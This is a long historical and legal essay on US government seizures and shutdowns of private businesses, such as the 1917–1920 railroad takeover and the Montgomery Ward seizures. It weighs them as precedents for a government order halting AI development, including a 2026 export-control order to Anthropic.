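# Government Seizures and Shutdowns of Private Industry as Precedents for Halting AI

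## The government's tools and the questions to ask of each

The United States government has repeatedly taken control of private businesses, or ordered them to stop work, because a president or Congress judged that an emergency required it. It ran the railroads during the First World War. During the Second World War it seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). It has also closed banks and gold mines and grounded civil aircraft. These episodes produced statutes, court rulings and practical experience, and they are the nearest thing American law has to a precedent for an order halting artificial intelligence.

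On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic, a leading AI company, to keep its two most advanced models from all foreign nationals. The company shut both off for every customer to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the restriction on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), but it had shown that a federal agency could take a leading AI system out of general use.

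### Four tools

In a seizure, the government takes possession of a business and runs it, usually through the existing managers, while the private owners keep title. In a typical case from November 1944, a labour dispute had stopped some war plants around Toledo, Ohio, and threatened others. In *Executive Order 9496*, Roosevelt (1944) directed the Secretary of War to take over the plants of eight companies, including the vehicle maker Willys-Overland. The existing terms of employment stayed in force, managers were to continue their work as far as possible, and the Secretary had to return each plant within 60 days of finding that its output had recovered. In a requisition, by contrast, the government acquires property, or the use of it, in return for payment.

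A halt order requires people to stop an activity but leaves them in control of their business. When the country entered the First World War in April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson used a wartime clause of the Radio Act of 1912 to put radio under the Navy. The Navy seized about 50 commercial stations and closed all the rest, along with every amateur operator, as Hanna recounts in *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*. The amateurs ran no service that the Navy wanted to continue, so they only had to stop transmitting.

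A priority-rated order changes which customers a company serves first, but the company still runs itself, makes the goods and gets paid for them. Under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can make a company accept a federal contract and put it first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A rated order goes ahead of unrated work and work with a lower rating, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert to contractors from the law firm Haynes Boone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government gave this priority to contracts for vaccines.

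The last tool is refusing or withdrawing a licence for an activity that the law forbids without one. For example, under the Atomic Energy Act as amended by 1951, nobody could lawfully possess or transfer fissionable material without the Atomic Energy Commission's authorisation, according to a Senate special committee's *A Brief History of Emergency Powers in the United States* (1974). Export controls work the same way for goods and technical data leaving the country. The Commerce Department can impose a new licence requirement on a single company by private letter, known as an is-informed letter, as it did with Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of such controls on AI models unprecedented.

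These tools require very different amounts of work from the government. After a seizure, officials are responsible for payrolls, suppliers and customers. Under a licence requirement, the activity is unlawful until officials approve it, so they can block it by not acting on an application.

### Where the power comes from

The most secure basis for any of these orders is a statute that Congress has already passed. Roosevelt's Toledo order rested on a 1940 law, which Congress had widened in 1943 with wartime labour disputes in mind. Another standing provision, which OpenJurist prints as *10 USC 2538*, lets the president, in war or when war is imminent, order from any manufacturer the kind of product it normally makes or could make. The manufacturer must fill that order before all others, and the government may seize the plant if it refuses. Congress has also authorized shutdowns. A 1942 amendment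 to the Communications Act allowed the president, in war or under threat of war, to close any wire communication facility in the country. In 1974 the Senate Special Committee counted at least 470 significant emergency statutes with no time limit.

Other powers do expire. The 1943 labour disputes law expired in 1947. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The group counts at least 53 renewals of the Act since 1950 and at least two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in the autumn of 2025. The Act was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to December 11. The extension was part of a stopgap funding bill that became law in early September, according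 to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

The next renewal could also narrow the Act. Currently, the president may use Title I whenever he judges it necessary or appropriate for the national defence. He must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

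Congress can also supply the authority afterwards. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks by proclamation, and Congress then passed the Emergency Banking Act, which approved the closure. Later ratification lets a president act at once, but Congress may refuse to give it. Congress can also legislate both before and after a seizure. Wilson took the railroads under a 1916 law, and a few months after the takeover Congress decided how the government would run them and what it would pay.

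A president who acts without a statute can only claim that the Constitution itself gives him the power. Theodore Roosevelt saw the president as a steward of the people, free to do whatever the nation needed unless the Constitution or the laws forbade it. His successor, William Howard Taft, answered that a president has only the powers he can trace to a specific grant, with no "undefined residuum" to use in the public interest. The US Supreme Court took a position closer to Taft's in 1952, when it held that President Truman, in seizing the steel mills without a statute, had claimed a lawmaking power that belongs to Congress alone.

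In practice, presidents have cited every source of authority they could. The Toledo order invoked the Constitution, the office of Commander in Chief and the statutes in one sentence, so that if one was rejected, another might still justify the order. Compensation is another reason for a president to seek Congress's support. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and only Congress can grant the payment. The Senate Special Committee's history therefore treats the general power to take property for public use as a weak basis for a president acting alone, unless he has good reason to expect Congress to pass a compensation measure.

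### Three tests

How useful a past intervention is as a precedent depends on whether the order was lawful, whether the government could enforce it on people who did not want to obey, and whether it could last politically until it had met its purpose. An order can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, so each needs its own evidence.

A company's compliance with a government order is poor evidence that the order is lawful. The company may comply because a legal fight would be slow, or because it depends on the government's goodwill in other matters. Anthropic had shut off its models by the day after the Commerce Department's letter, yet a week later Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described open legal questions about whether export law lets the government decide who may use an AI system.

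Enforcement is hard to judge from past takeovers because many owners did not mind losing control. The telephone and telegraph companies, which the government took over in July 1918, had welcomed the prospect and expected a windfall for their shareholders. Western Union was facing a strike, and its president, Newcomb Carlton, told the Senate that he preferred nationalization to a union. Their takeover is very little evidence of what happens when an owner resists.

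The arms maker Smith & Wesson is a better test. It had fired workers for breaking contracts that barred them from joining a union, and it was in a dispute with the National War Labor Board, a federal agency, over taking them back. The War Department seized the factory in September 1918 and ran it until early 1919 through a federally owned corporation. Hanna reports that the company later received 30 percent of the compensation it had claimed and did not appeal. Enforcement in this case meant putting someone else in charge of the factory, which was possible because the dispute was with the owner and the workers who made the guns had no evident reason to stop.

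The telephone takeover offers more lessons about politics. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, held down wages and opposed collective bargaining. Service was poor, and a strike followed. Organised labour, which might have defended public ownership, turned against it. The government had a bill ready to make the arrangement permanent, but dropped the plan and returned the networks to their owners in 1919. The takeover lasted long enough for a wartime measure, but the attempt to make it permanent failed within about a year.

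### What an order could reach in an AI system

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights. As the Centre for Future Generations explains in *Beyond the binary*, the weights determine how the model behaves by setting how much importance it gives to each part of a user's input. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable chips can run the model.

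Developers train a model by using very large numbers of specialised chips, often for weeks or months, to gradually adjust its weights as it processes enormous quantities of text and other data. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and a single copy needs far fewer chips for it. Most training and most large-scale inference happen in data centres, which are large buildings that house the chips with their power supply and cooling and use a lot of electricity. An order to halt training would be different from an order to halt inference, because a company could stop training and still sell access to every model it had already built.

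The effect of an order to halt a model also depends on where the weights are. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers, and customers use it over the internet without receiving the weights. This is why Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone at short notice. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can take down the download page but cannot recall the copies people already have. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months, so an order that reached only hosted models would leave capable systems running.

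### Keeping an industry running and stopping it

This history is hard to use mainly because most seizures were meant to keep goods and services flowing, while an order halting AI would be meant to interrupt work. According to the Senate Special Committee's history, defenders of seizure in labour disputes valued it as a way to maintain an essential service while the two sides kept negotiating. Roosevelt said he took the Toledo plants because interruptions there would impede the war effort.

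That reversal affects all three tests. On the law, several of the strongest statutes are meant to get things made. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders for a product ahead of other customers' orders, which doesn't obviously help an official who wants nobody to have the product. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the Act came up in a dispute with an AI company in February 2026, but in that dispute the Pentagon was pressing a company whose chief executive had objected to unchecked government use of AI. A president who used a production statute to seize a data centre and switch it off would be asking a court to read the statute against its evident aim.

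Enforcing a halt would also differ from enforcing a seizure. At a seized factory, the workers wanted their wages and the customers wanted their goods, and the government would see output fall if the arrangement broke down. Under a halt, workers and customers lose by obeying, and a breach may be hard to notice because a forbidden training run looks much like any other heavy computing from outside the building. A seizure also had a natural end, as at Toledo, where the plants were to go back to their owners once production recovered. The benefit of an AI halt would be a harm that never happened, which is difficult to show to a public that feels the losses every day, and somebody would have to decide when the danger had passed.

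Hanna, who is sympathetic to public ownership, makes a similar leap when he argues that the long American record of nationalization makes it plausible for the government to take over the large fossil fuel companies and close them down. The record supports the plausibility of a takeover, since Washington took over railroads that made up about a twelfth of the economy. It gives much less support to the plausibility of a closure, because the government took the railroads to move soldiers and war materials, and the arms factories to get arms.

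The government has halted private activity in a few cases, including amateur radio in 1917, the banks, the gold mines and the grounded aircraft. These cases matter more here than their small number suggests. Seizures are also relevant to an AI halt when they raise the same questions, such as how judges treat a claim of emergency power or what payment owners will accept. If a seizure worked because nearly everyone involved wanted the work to continue, its lesson does not apply to a halt.

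## Taking over a whole industry: the railroads, 1917–1920

At the end of 1916 the American railroad industry had 397,014 miles of track, 2,905 companies and about 1.7 million employees, according to McAdoo's *Report to the President* (1918). A year later the federal government took control of nearly all the railroads under a single sentence in an army spending bill, and the owners did not sue to stop it. Their reasons for not suing matter for an AI halt, because some of them depended on the trains continuing to run.

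### The congestion of 1917

The railroads first tried to organise themselves. On April 11, 1917, days after the country entered the war, they pledged to put national service ahead of competition, and a committee called the Railroads' War Board began to direct traffic. It pooled box cars, cut passenger trains and persuaded shippers to load cars 10 percent beyond their marked capacity. By December the railroads had moved almost 1.9 million troops. The arrangement was weak because each company still kept its own customers and carried its own freight wherever it could, as the Princeton economist Frank Dixon explains in *Railroads and Government* (1922).

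The companies had a good reason for this, because a railroad that sent freight over a rival's emptier line lost the income, and federal law forbade competitors to share it. According to *The Great Railroad War*, a Railway Age review of a book on the period, the War Board asked the Attorney General to promise not to prosecute, and he refused as long as the law stood. Government departments made the congestion worse. Almost any official could attach a priority tag to a shipment, and at times more than 80 percent of the freight on the rails had one, so the tags were little help in deciding what to move first. Then an exceptionally hard winter blocked the ports. When the government took over, the eastern lines were holding about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal, although traffic west of Chicago was moving freely.

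Dixon thinks the companies might have coped with the traffic if Congress had suspended the antitrust laws. Their finances were a harder problem. They needed capital while the Treasury wanted investors to buy war bonds, and they needed higher rates, which regulators were slow to grant. Workers were also asking for more pay as living costs rose. Railway Age reports that by the end of the year the War Board and railroad managers were themselves asking the federal government to run the lines as one system.

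### One sentence in a spending bill

In the Army Appropriations Act of August 29, 1916, Congress had already authorized the president, in time of war and through the Secretary of War, to take possession of any transportation system and use it for troops, war material or other emergency purposes "as may be needful or desirable". The provision required neither a hearing nor another vote. It also let him keep other traffic off the rails as far as necessary to make room for more urgent trains, which is the closest the Act came to a power to halt anything.

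Wilson (1917) used this power in a proclamation of December 26 and took possession of the railroads at noon on December 28. In *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (1917), he called the conflict "a war of resources no less than of men". He made his Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, Director General of Railroads as well. Company boards, officers and employees were to keep working in their companies' names until McAdoo ordered otherwise. State and federal regulations stayed in force, but McAdoo's orders outranked them. His first order, on December 29, let railroads ignore established freight routes, overriding shippers' legal right to choose how their goods travelled.

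The government could take over such a large workforce in two days because almost nobody had to change jobs. McAdoo later divided the country into regions, seven by the summer of 1918, and put an experienced railroad executive in charge of each. These directors and the managers below them had to give up their company posts so that they answered only to the government. Many company presidents became federal managers of their own lines, but Dixon notes that McAdoo sometimes passed over the president for a subordinate whose loyalty seemed more certain.

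### The guaranteed return

The newspaper article *President Outlines Views in Address* reports that on January 4, 1918, Wilson asked Congress to guarantee the companies an income and to appropriate $500 million. The U.S. Congress (1918) granted both in the Federal Control Act of March 21. The president could promise each railroad an annual payment of up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 30, 1917. Operating income meant revenue minus running costs and ordinary taxes, adjusted for rents on shared equipment and facilities. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, certified the average. The government kept any operating income above the guarantee and covered any shortfall. It also had to return each railroad in substantially as good repair as when it took control.

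Suppose a railroad had operating income of $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in the three years. The government could agree to pay the company the average, $10 million a year, regardless of what the line earned under federal control. If the line earned $7 million in a year, the Treasury would lose $3 million, and if it earned $13 million, the Treasury would gain $3 million.

A company that refused the terms still lost control of its trains, but it could dispute the compensation. The government could pay it up to 90 percent of the estimated sum, or $9 million a year in this example, while three referees worked out what it was owed. Either side could then go to the Court of Claims, a federal court for money claims against the government. If the final figure was $11 million, the company would receive the remaining $2 million with 6 percent interest, and if it was $8 million, the company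 would have to repay $1 million with interest at the same rate.

Negotiations over a standard contract lasted until late October 1918, weeks before the fighting ended, so the government ran the railroads for most of the war without agreed terms. In the end, 161 large railroads (those with annual revenue of at least $1 million) signed contracts worth $812.5 million a year, while another 57 large railroads and terminal companies never signed. The annual bill for all companies, with or without contracts, was about $945 million.

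Critics called this extravagant. Dixon judges it fair, because the three years included one of the weakest in recent memory as well as the most profitable on record. But the formula worked badly for some companies. The Southern Railway had just made large improvements that had not yet raised its earnings, so the government collected much of the benefit, and the Southern refused to sign. Congress had allowed the president to negotiate a different sum in exceptional cases, but each negotiation took time.

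### Why the owners accepted it

The guarantee removed most of the railroads' financial risk when that risk was high. Dixon doubts that any but the strongest companies could have survived the rise in wages and prices on their own. Hanna credits the generous payments with muting corporate opposition. Regular dividends continued, and the proclamation explicitly preserved the rights of shareholders and creditors to just compensation. The day after Wilson signed it, the newspaper article *Government Will Furnish Equipment* (1917) reported that a railroad could reject the proposed payment and go to arbitration.

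The owners also had reason to expect their property back. The Act limited federal control to 21 months after the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty, and Congress declared it emergency legislation that did not decide future ownership. Most people supported the war, and few would have defended an owner who obstructed troop trains. The Act also made knowingly interfering with federal control a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, but the payments gave owners little reason to risk it.

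An AI halt could copy the end date and perhaps the public support, but the income guarantee would be much more expensive to copy. In 1918, revenue from running the trains covered most of what the government owed the railroads' owners. If the government had stopped the trains, the Treasury would have had to pay the whole $945 million a year, plus the cost of maintaining idle track. A halted AI company would earn nothing from the halted work, so taxpayers would have to fund almost all of any payments the government promised in place of that income.

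### Traffic, wages and rates

Federal control cleared the eastern congestion. McAdoo reported in September 1918 that the backlog of loaded cars was gone, although the end of winter must have helped. Freight traffic in 1918 was 11 percent above its 1916 level and nearly 3 percent above 1917. The average load rose from 27.0 tons per car in 1917 to 29.1 tons, which Dixon credits largely to the War Board's earlier campaign. But each car covered slightly less distance per day than in 1917, which offset some of the gain from fuller cars.

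Workers gained a great deal. A wage commission recommended increases over December 1915 pay that ranged from 43 percent for the lowest paid to almost nothing for people earning nearly $250 a month. McAdoo broadly adopted them, made eight hours the basic working day, and ordered equal pay for women and Black employees doing the same work as white men. By the spring of 1920, the successive increases had added an estimated $965 million a year to operating costs, more than the annual payment to the owners. The board that advised on wages said, however, that workers in comparable jobs elsewhere had generally received larger increases.

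To pay for this, McAdoo raised freight rates by 25 percent in June 1918 and set a minimum passenger fare of three cents a mile. Private railroads had needed long hearings before federal and state commissions to get much smaller increases. McAdoo announced his increases on May 25 without public discussion, and Congress had deliberately left the Commission without the power to suspend them. Neither he nor Walker Hines, who succeeded him at the start of 1919, ordered another general increase.

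### The dispute over the deficits

The railroads' operating income fell more than $200 million short of the guaranteed payments in 1918 and nearly $400 million short in 1919. Over the 26 months of federal control, the gap exceeded $900 million. By 1921 the official settling the accounts expected an operating loss of over $1.2 billion, including other claims. Congress also extended the guarantee for six months after the railroads returned to their owners, which cost about $668 million. Dixon puts the total at no less than $1.85 billion.

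Hines blamed the shortfall partly on timing, because the wage increases applied from January 1918 but the higher rates only from June. He calculated that raising rates in January would have prevented any cumulative shortfall until October 1919. He attributed the bad results of 1919 to the slump after the armistice and to strikes in the steel and coal industries. Opponents of federal control said the government had put several hundred thousand unnecessary people on the payroll. Dixon rejects that charge because total hours worked fell slightly between 1916 and 1919. The workforce grew from 1.65 million to 1.89 million over those years because the working day became shorter.

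Dixon attributes the deficit mainly to the labour policy and the refusal to raise rates again. He also thinks the guarantee weakened managers' interest in controlling costs, since their companies received the same income whatever happened. Prices support his point about rates. By 1919 wholesale prices were 112 percent above their 1913 level, but the average freight charge had risen only 35 percent. Hines defended the restraint by arguing that another increase would unsettle business and give sellers an excuse to raise prices further. Much of the deficit therefore came from a decision to charge taxpayers instead of shippers, so it is weak evidence of whether private managers would have run the trains more cheaply. Dixon doubts that they would have done much better in 1919.

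The losses also made the takeover dependent on Congress. Early in 1919 the Railroad Administration asked for another $750 million, but a Senate filibuster blocked it. Officials put off paying bills, called in loans and persuaded the War Department to pay $100 million in claims before the paperwork was ready. The money from Congress did not arrive until July. By withholding it, Congress had nearly made the railroads unmanageable without voting to end federal control.

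### North Dakota's challenge

The main legal challenge to McAdoo's rates came from North Dakota, whose utilities commission sued in February 1919 to stop them from applying to journeys within the state. The state's highest court ordered the Director General to charge the lower local rates. Thirty-seven states and an association of state regulators filed a brief in the case. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the order on June 2 in *Northern Pac. Ry. Co. v. North Dakota* (1919). Chief Justice Edward White wrote that Congress had given the federal government complete possession of the railroads, including the power to set every rate, and that state authority had to yield to the war power.

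The Court upheld the wartime rates even though the fighting had ended more than six months earlier. The ruling strongly supports the view that a federal order can override state law when Congress has clearly granted the power. It offers much weaker support for the view that Congress can grant that power, because both sides accepted that Congress could pass the Act and argued only about its meaning. The ruling also left open what an unwilling owner could demand. The Northern Pacific was receiving its agreed payment and had no stake in the rates, so it asked the court to drop it from the case.

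### The telephone and telegraph lines

The 1916 Act covered transportation, so Wilson needed new authority to take the country's telephone and telegraph systems. Congress gave it to him in a joint resolution of July 16, 1918, and six days later he proclaimed the takeover. The companies signed contracts that gave the Post Office control of their operations and revenue, and the government combined rival networks into national ones. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld this takeover too, according to the trade publication Broadband Breakfast.

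The military case for taking over the telephone system was weaker than it had been for the railroads. Burleson, the Postmaster General, had wanted the Post Office to run the telephone system since well before the war. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010), a blog post, argues that no specific wartime need clearly justified taking the whole system. The threatened strike at Western Union is some evidence of such a need, but the government also took the companies' international cables only days before the fighting ended.

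After a year of poor service and labour trouble, the government gave the networks back. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) concludes that the episode shows the limits of relying on war to justify extraordinary measures, and stresses how hard it is for a government to oversee an industry with fast-changing technology and heavy investment needs. Officials would face the same difficulty if they seized an AI company and tried to keep it competitive, but would largely avoid it if they only wanted to stop its work.

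### The Plumb Plan and the return of the lines

After the armistice, McAdoo proposed keeping the railroads under federal control until January 1924 so that the country could test a unified system in peacetime. Dixon saw some merit in the idea but reports that the public "would have none of it". People were impatient with wartime controls, and five more years of federal loans might have left the companies too indebted to become independent again.

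The railroad unions wanted permanent public ownership. Most of their leaders had opposed it before the war, but federal control had brought workers higher pay, the eight-hour day and national agreements on working conditions. Under the Plumb Plan, named after the lawyer who wrote it for the unions, the government would buy the railroads and lease them to a public corporation. The U.S. president, the operating officials and the other employees would each choose five of its fifteen directors. The government and the workforce would share any surplus equally, and when the government's half exceeded 5 percent of revenue, the Commission would have to cut rates. Business groups attacked the cost of buying the lines, and the plan had almost no influence in Congress.

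Wilson announced in May 1919 that he would return the railroads at the end of the year, and in December he moved the date to March 1, 1920. Public impatience ended federal control well before the law required it. The 21-month legal deadline had not started to run, because the Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles in November.

When the government prepared to return the lines, cars were scattered across the country and most companies could not yet cover their costs at existing rates. In the Transportation Act, which Wilson signed on February 28, 1920, Congress therefore offered them another six months of guaranteed income. Thirty-nine large railroads declined. Congress also barred rate cuts before September without the Commission's approval, and told the Commission to set rates that would give the railroads of each region, taken together, a return of about 5.5 percent on the value of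 their property. A company that earned more than 6 percent had to pay half of the excess into a federal fund for railroad loans and equipment.

The government went back to regulating the railroads, with wider powers than it had held before the war. It also had years of accounts to settle, including claims that it had let track and cars deteriorate. The companies' maintenance claims were on course to reach $700 million to $800 million, but by July 1921 the government had settled the first $226 million of them for $68 million. Coolidge appointed a new Director General of Railroads by proclamation on December 14, 1925, almost six years after federal operation ended.

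## Taking over a company that resists: Montgomery Ward, 1944–1945

The government seized Montgomery Ward, the country's second-largest mail-order retailer, twice during the Second World War. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, resisted both times. The railroad companies cooperated with their takeover, so Montgomery Ward is a better test of enforcement.

### How a wartime seizure normally ran

Ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, leaders of business and organised labour agreed that there should be no strikes or lockouts for the rest of the war. In January 1942 Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board to settle disputes instead, with equal numbers of members from business, labour and the public. The Board could not enforce its rulings, but it rarely needed to. By October 1944 the Board and its branches had handled about 362,000 cases and referred only 31 to the president, according to Judge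 Evans's appeals court opinion in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945).

If an employer or a union still refused to obey, the president could direct a department, by executive order, to take possession of the business. An officer arrived to take charge, and officials put up notices, such as the coal mine poster reproduced in the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. In most cases the company cooperated and ran the plant as the government's agent, according to the Army's official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower*. The Army reviewed any serious punishment of workers in the first tense days, but after that it usually accepted the managers' recommendations.

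This could go smoothly, as it did in June 1941, before the country entered the war and before the Board existed. Workers had struck at North American Aviation's military aircraft plant in Inglewood, California. Roosevelt (1941), in *Executive Order 8773*, directed the Secretary of War to take over the plant and protect employees who went back to work. He named no statute and left the company's compensation to later orders. *Army Takes Over Plant*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, quotes the telegram the local commander soon sent: "Strike broken wide open. Employees streaming in". Roosevelt ordered the Army to give up the plant on July 2, about three weeks after it arrived (*North American Aviation, Inc. Executive order*, 1941).

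EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court* reports more than fifty domestic seizures during the war. In many of them, as at Inglewood, the owner had no reason to resist because the government was acting against a strike.

### From restoring production to enforcing rulings

Air Associates, a New Jersey maker of aircraft parts, was an early exception. Its managers refused to cooperate with federal mediators, and in October 1941 the government sent 2,100 soldiers with machine guns and fixed bayonets, according to TIME. Output soon returned to normal, but talks with the union resumed only after the War Department persuaded the company's directors to replace the managers. The Army left at the end of December, after the company and the union signed a contract. Within three months production had fallen behind again, and it recovered only when the old managers regained control, which suggests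 that the plant still needed them.

That remedy was unavailable at S. A. Woods, a Boston machinery company that made shells for the Army, because the president and vice president held a controlling interest. The company had rejected a Board ruling in August 1942, but there was no strike and the shell plant was in full production when the Army arrived. The Army eventually hired a Texas manufacturer to run the business and accept the union's terms. This worked, but it kept the Army involved with the company for three years. Officials continued the shell contracts even after they could buy shells more cheaply elsewhere, because they feared that closing the plant would damage the government's labour policy.

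By late 1943 the Army was seizing businesses whose goods it did not need, including tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, that processed leather for pocketbooks. In a private memo, a War Department labour official wrote that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". It wanted to prevent strikes and make both sides obey the Board. These later seizures are closer to an AI halt than the railroad takeover was, because their main purpose was to make a private organisation follow a rule.

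### The War Labor Disputes Act

Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, also called the Smith–Connally Act, over Roosevelt's veto on June 25, 1943, after a strike by coal miners. Roosevelt had objected that it would encourage strikes, but he went on to use it repeatedly.

The new Act amended a 1940 law that let the president seize a plant if its owner refused a government order for war goods. Section 3 removed the need for such an order. It covered "any plant, mine, or facility equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of articles that might be required for the war effort or useful to it. Before acting, the president had to investigate, then find and proclaim that a labour disturbance had interrupted the plant's operation, that the interruption would unduly impede or delay the war effort, and that seizure was necessary to keep the plant operating. Other sections set penalties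 for interfering with a seized plant and generally preserved the existing terms of employment.

This language did not clearly cover Montgomery Ward. The company sold nearly $600 million of goods a year to about 30 million customers, through more than 600 stores and a mail-order catalogue. Its three factories made less than 2 percent of what it sold. The company argued that a shop or a mail-order warehouse was not equipped to produce anything, so section 3 did not apply.

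The government replied that the war economy depended on the company. About a fifth of the manufactured goods that American farmers bought came from Montgomery Ward, according to Waxman and Weitzman. The company had also filed 35,466 applications for priority in obtaining scarce goods, stating that it needed the goods for the war effort. The applications weakened its claim to be an ordinary civilian retailer, although selling useful goods is still different from producing them.

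### The first seizure, April 1944

Avery had accepted a one-year contract with the union at his Chicago operations in December 1942, but only after Roosevelt personally ordered him to. He especially disliked the union security clause, which required union members to stay in the union for the length of the contract. TIME's *Business* reports that he saw it as a disguised closed shop, a workplace that employs only union members.

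When the contract expired, the company refused to renew it and said the union no longer represented most of the workers. The Board told the company to extend the contract until an election could settle the question. The company refused, and the union went on strike on April 12, 1944. Roosevelt telegraphed both sides on April 23, asking the workers to return and the company to keep the old terms until the vote. The workers went back, but Avery still refused.

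Attorney General Francis Biddle had already prepared the legal case for a seizure in an opinion of April 22, the Justice Department's *Powers of the President under war labor disputes act to seize properties* (1944). He concluded that section 3 covered the company, but Waxman and Weitzman point out that he did not analyse the section's wording. He also made the broader claim that, even without the statute, the president's constitutional powers in wartime allowed him to take reasonable steps against labour disturbances that seriously threatened the war effort. The Truman administration reused much of the government's constitutional argument from the Montgomery Ward litigation when it seized the steel mills in 1952.

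In *Executive Order 9438* of April 25, Roosevelt (1944) told the Secretary of Commerce to take over the company's mail-order house, store and warehouse in Chicago and run them on the Board's terms. The Secretary could also exercise the company's contractual rights, which formally gave him nearly all the powers of an owner. Roosevelt cited the Constitution and the laws generally but named no statute. He justified the order as a response to existing and threatened interruptions, but the strikers had already returned, so its main effect would be to make the company accept the Board's ruling.

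A Commerce Department official went to see Avery on April 26, and a US marshal, eight deputies and almost four dozen soldiers followed. Avery would not cooperate. Biddle came the next day, and when Avery refused to leave his office, Biddle told the soldiers to remove him. Two of them carried the nearly 70-year-old chairman out of the building in a sitting position with his arms crossed. The American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018) recounts that he shouted "You New Dealer!" at Biddle on the way. A news photographer took a picture of the scene, and newspapers across the country ran it on their front pages.

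Resistance continued after Avery's removal. On May 4, FBI agents arrested an assistant operating manager as he was allegedly taking down a government poster, according to the newspaper article *Ward Official Seized by F.B.I*. The government had used the poster to tell employees that any dismissals since April 26 were invalid. Prosecutors charged him with stealing or injuring government property.

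### Public reaction and a quick return

A Gallup poll found that 61 percent of Americans thought the government had been wrong to take over Montgomery Ward, according to TIME's *The Press*. Charles Michelson, a former publicity chief for the Democratic Party, questioned how a poll could get such a definite answer about a dispute full of unsettled legal questions. His objection matters if the poll is taken as a judgment on the law, but the poll also measured political support, and the result was bad news for Roosevelt, who faced an election in November.

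Congress paid particular attention to Biddle's opinion. Representative Dewey, an Illinois Republican, called the ruling "highhanded and un-American" and drafted a resolution for an inquiry, according to the newspaper article *Biddle's Action Is Condemned*. A Democratic senator asked whether Biddle wanted to become an American Himmler. The House set up a select committee, whose majority report left the constitutional question open. A Senate subcommittee later published a scathing report. Biddle wrote afterwards that nothing else he did as Attorney General caused "more sharp resentment and blame".

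The workers voted on May 9. At a press conference that day (*Excerpts from the Press Conference*), Roosevelt said that either result would end the case, because the union would have no claim if it lost, and the management had already said it would continue the contract if the union won. The union won by a substantial majority, and the government gave the property back the same day. But the company refused to extend the old contract because it still objected to the union security clause and several other terms.

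The withdrawal also kept a court from deciding whether the seizure was legal. The government had asked a federal judge in Chicago for an injunction to stop the company from interfering, but the case ended once the government no longer held the property. The administration had lost much of its political support and gained neither a lasting settlement nor a legal precedent.

In the same month, the government seized and kept a Montgomery Ward factory in Springfield, Illinois, that made propellers and gun mounts for military aircraft. That seizure fit section 3 much more easily, and the company did not include it in the later court fight over its shops.

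### The second seizure, December 1944

By the end of the year the company was defying Board orders on wages, union security and other matters at sites from New York to Oregon. A strike began at its Detroit-area stores on December 9, and 200 local unions in the city pledged support. Officials feared the strike would spread to war plants. In a statement that the American Presidency Project reproduces, Roosevelt said the country could not condone "strikes by employers against their Government" any more than strikes by workers.

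The War Department did not want to run a mail-order business, arguing that this would draw soldiers away from the war and make the Army look like an intruder in civilian life. The same argument had kept the Army out in April, but the Commerce Department managed that first seizure so poorly that the Army now seemed to be the only choice. On December 28 the Army began taking over Montgomery Ward's properties in nine cities.

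The Army had learned from the photograph. TIME's *Labor* describes how Byron, the general in charge, left Avery at his desk and took the office next door. For a day, he and his staff had to use a pay telephone down the hall while soldiers installed a switchboard. Company officials refused to hand over the books, so other Army officers searched for them. Avery came to work every day and told reporters, "I am still running this place."

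He was exaggerating, but the Army found the business hard to run without him. It had to take control of the records, dismiss store managers and senior supervisors, and seize several more sites that were not involved in the dispute but were essential to those that were.

### The courts disagree about one word

On the day the Army moved in, the government asked a federal court to declare the seizure lawful and to forbid the company to interfere. The government lost on January 27, 1945. District Judge Sullivan (1945), in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, held that "production" and "distribution" mean different things, and could find no dictionary that treated one as including the other. Congress had authorized the seizure only of businesses equipped to produce something, so a business's usefulness to the war was not enough. He also noted that Congress had given the Board no means of enforcing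 its orders, and that another court had described them as at most advisory. Congress would have to say so if the company was to be bound by them.

Sullivan rejected Biddle's constitutional argument too. He accepted that a president could take property without a statute in an immediate military emergency, such as when troops needed a particular railroad. But the armed forces were well supplied, and the shops were far from any fighting. A possible future shortage caused by a labour dispute was not urgent enough.

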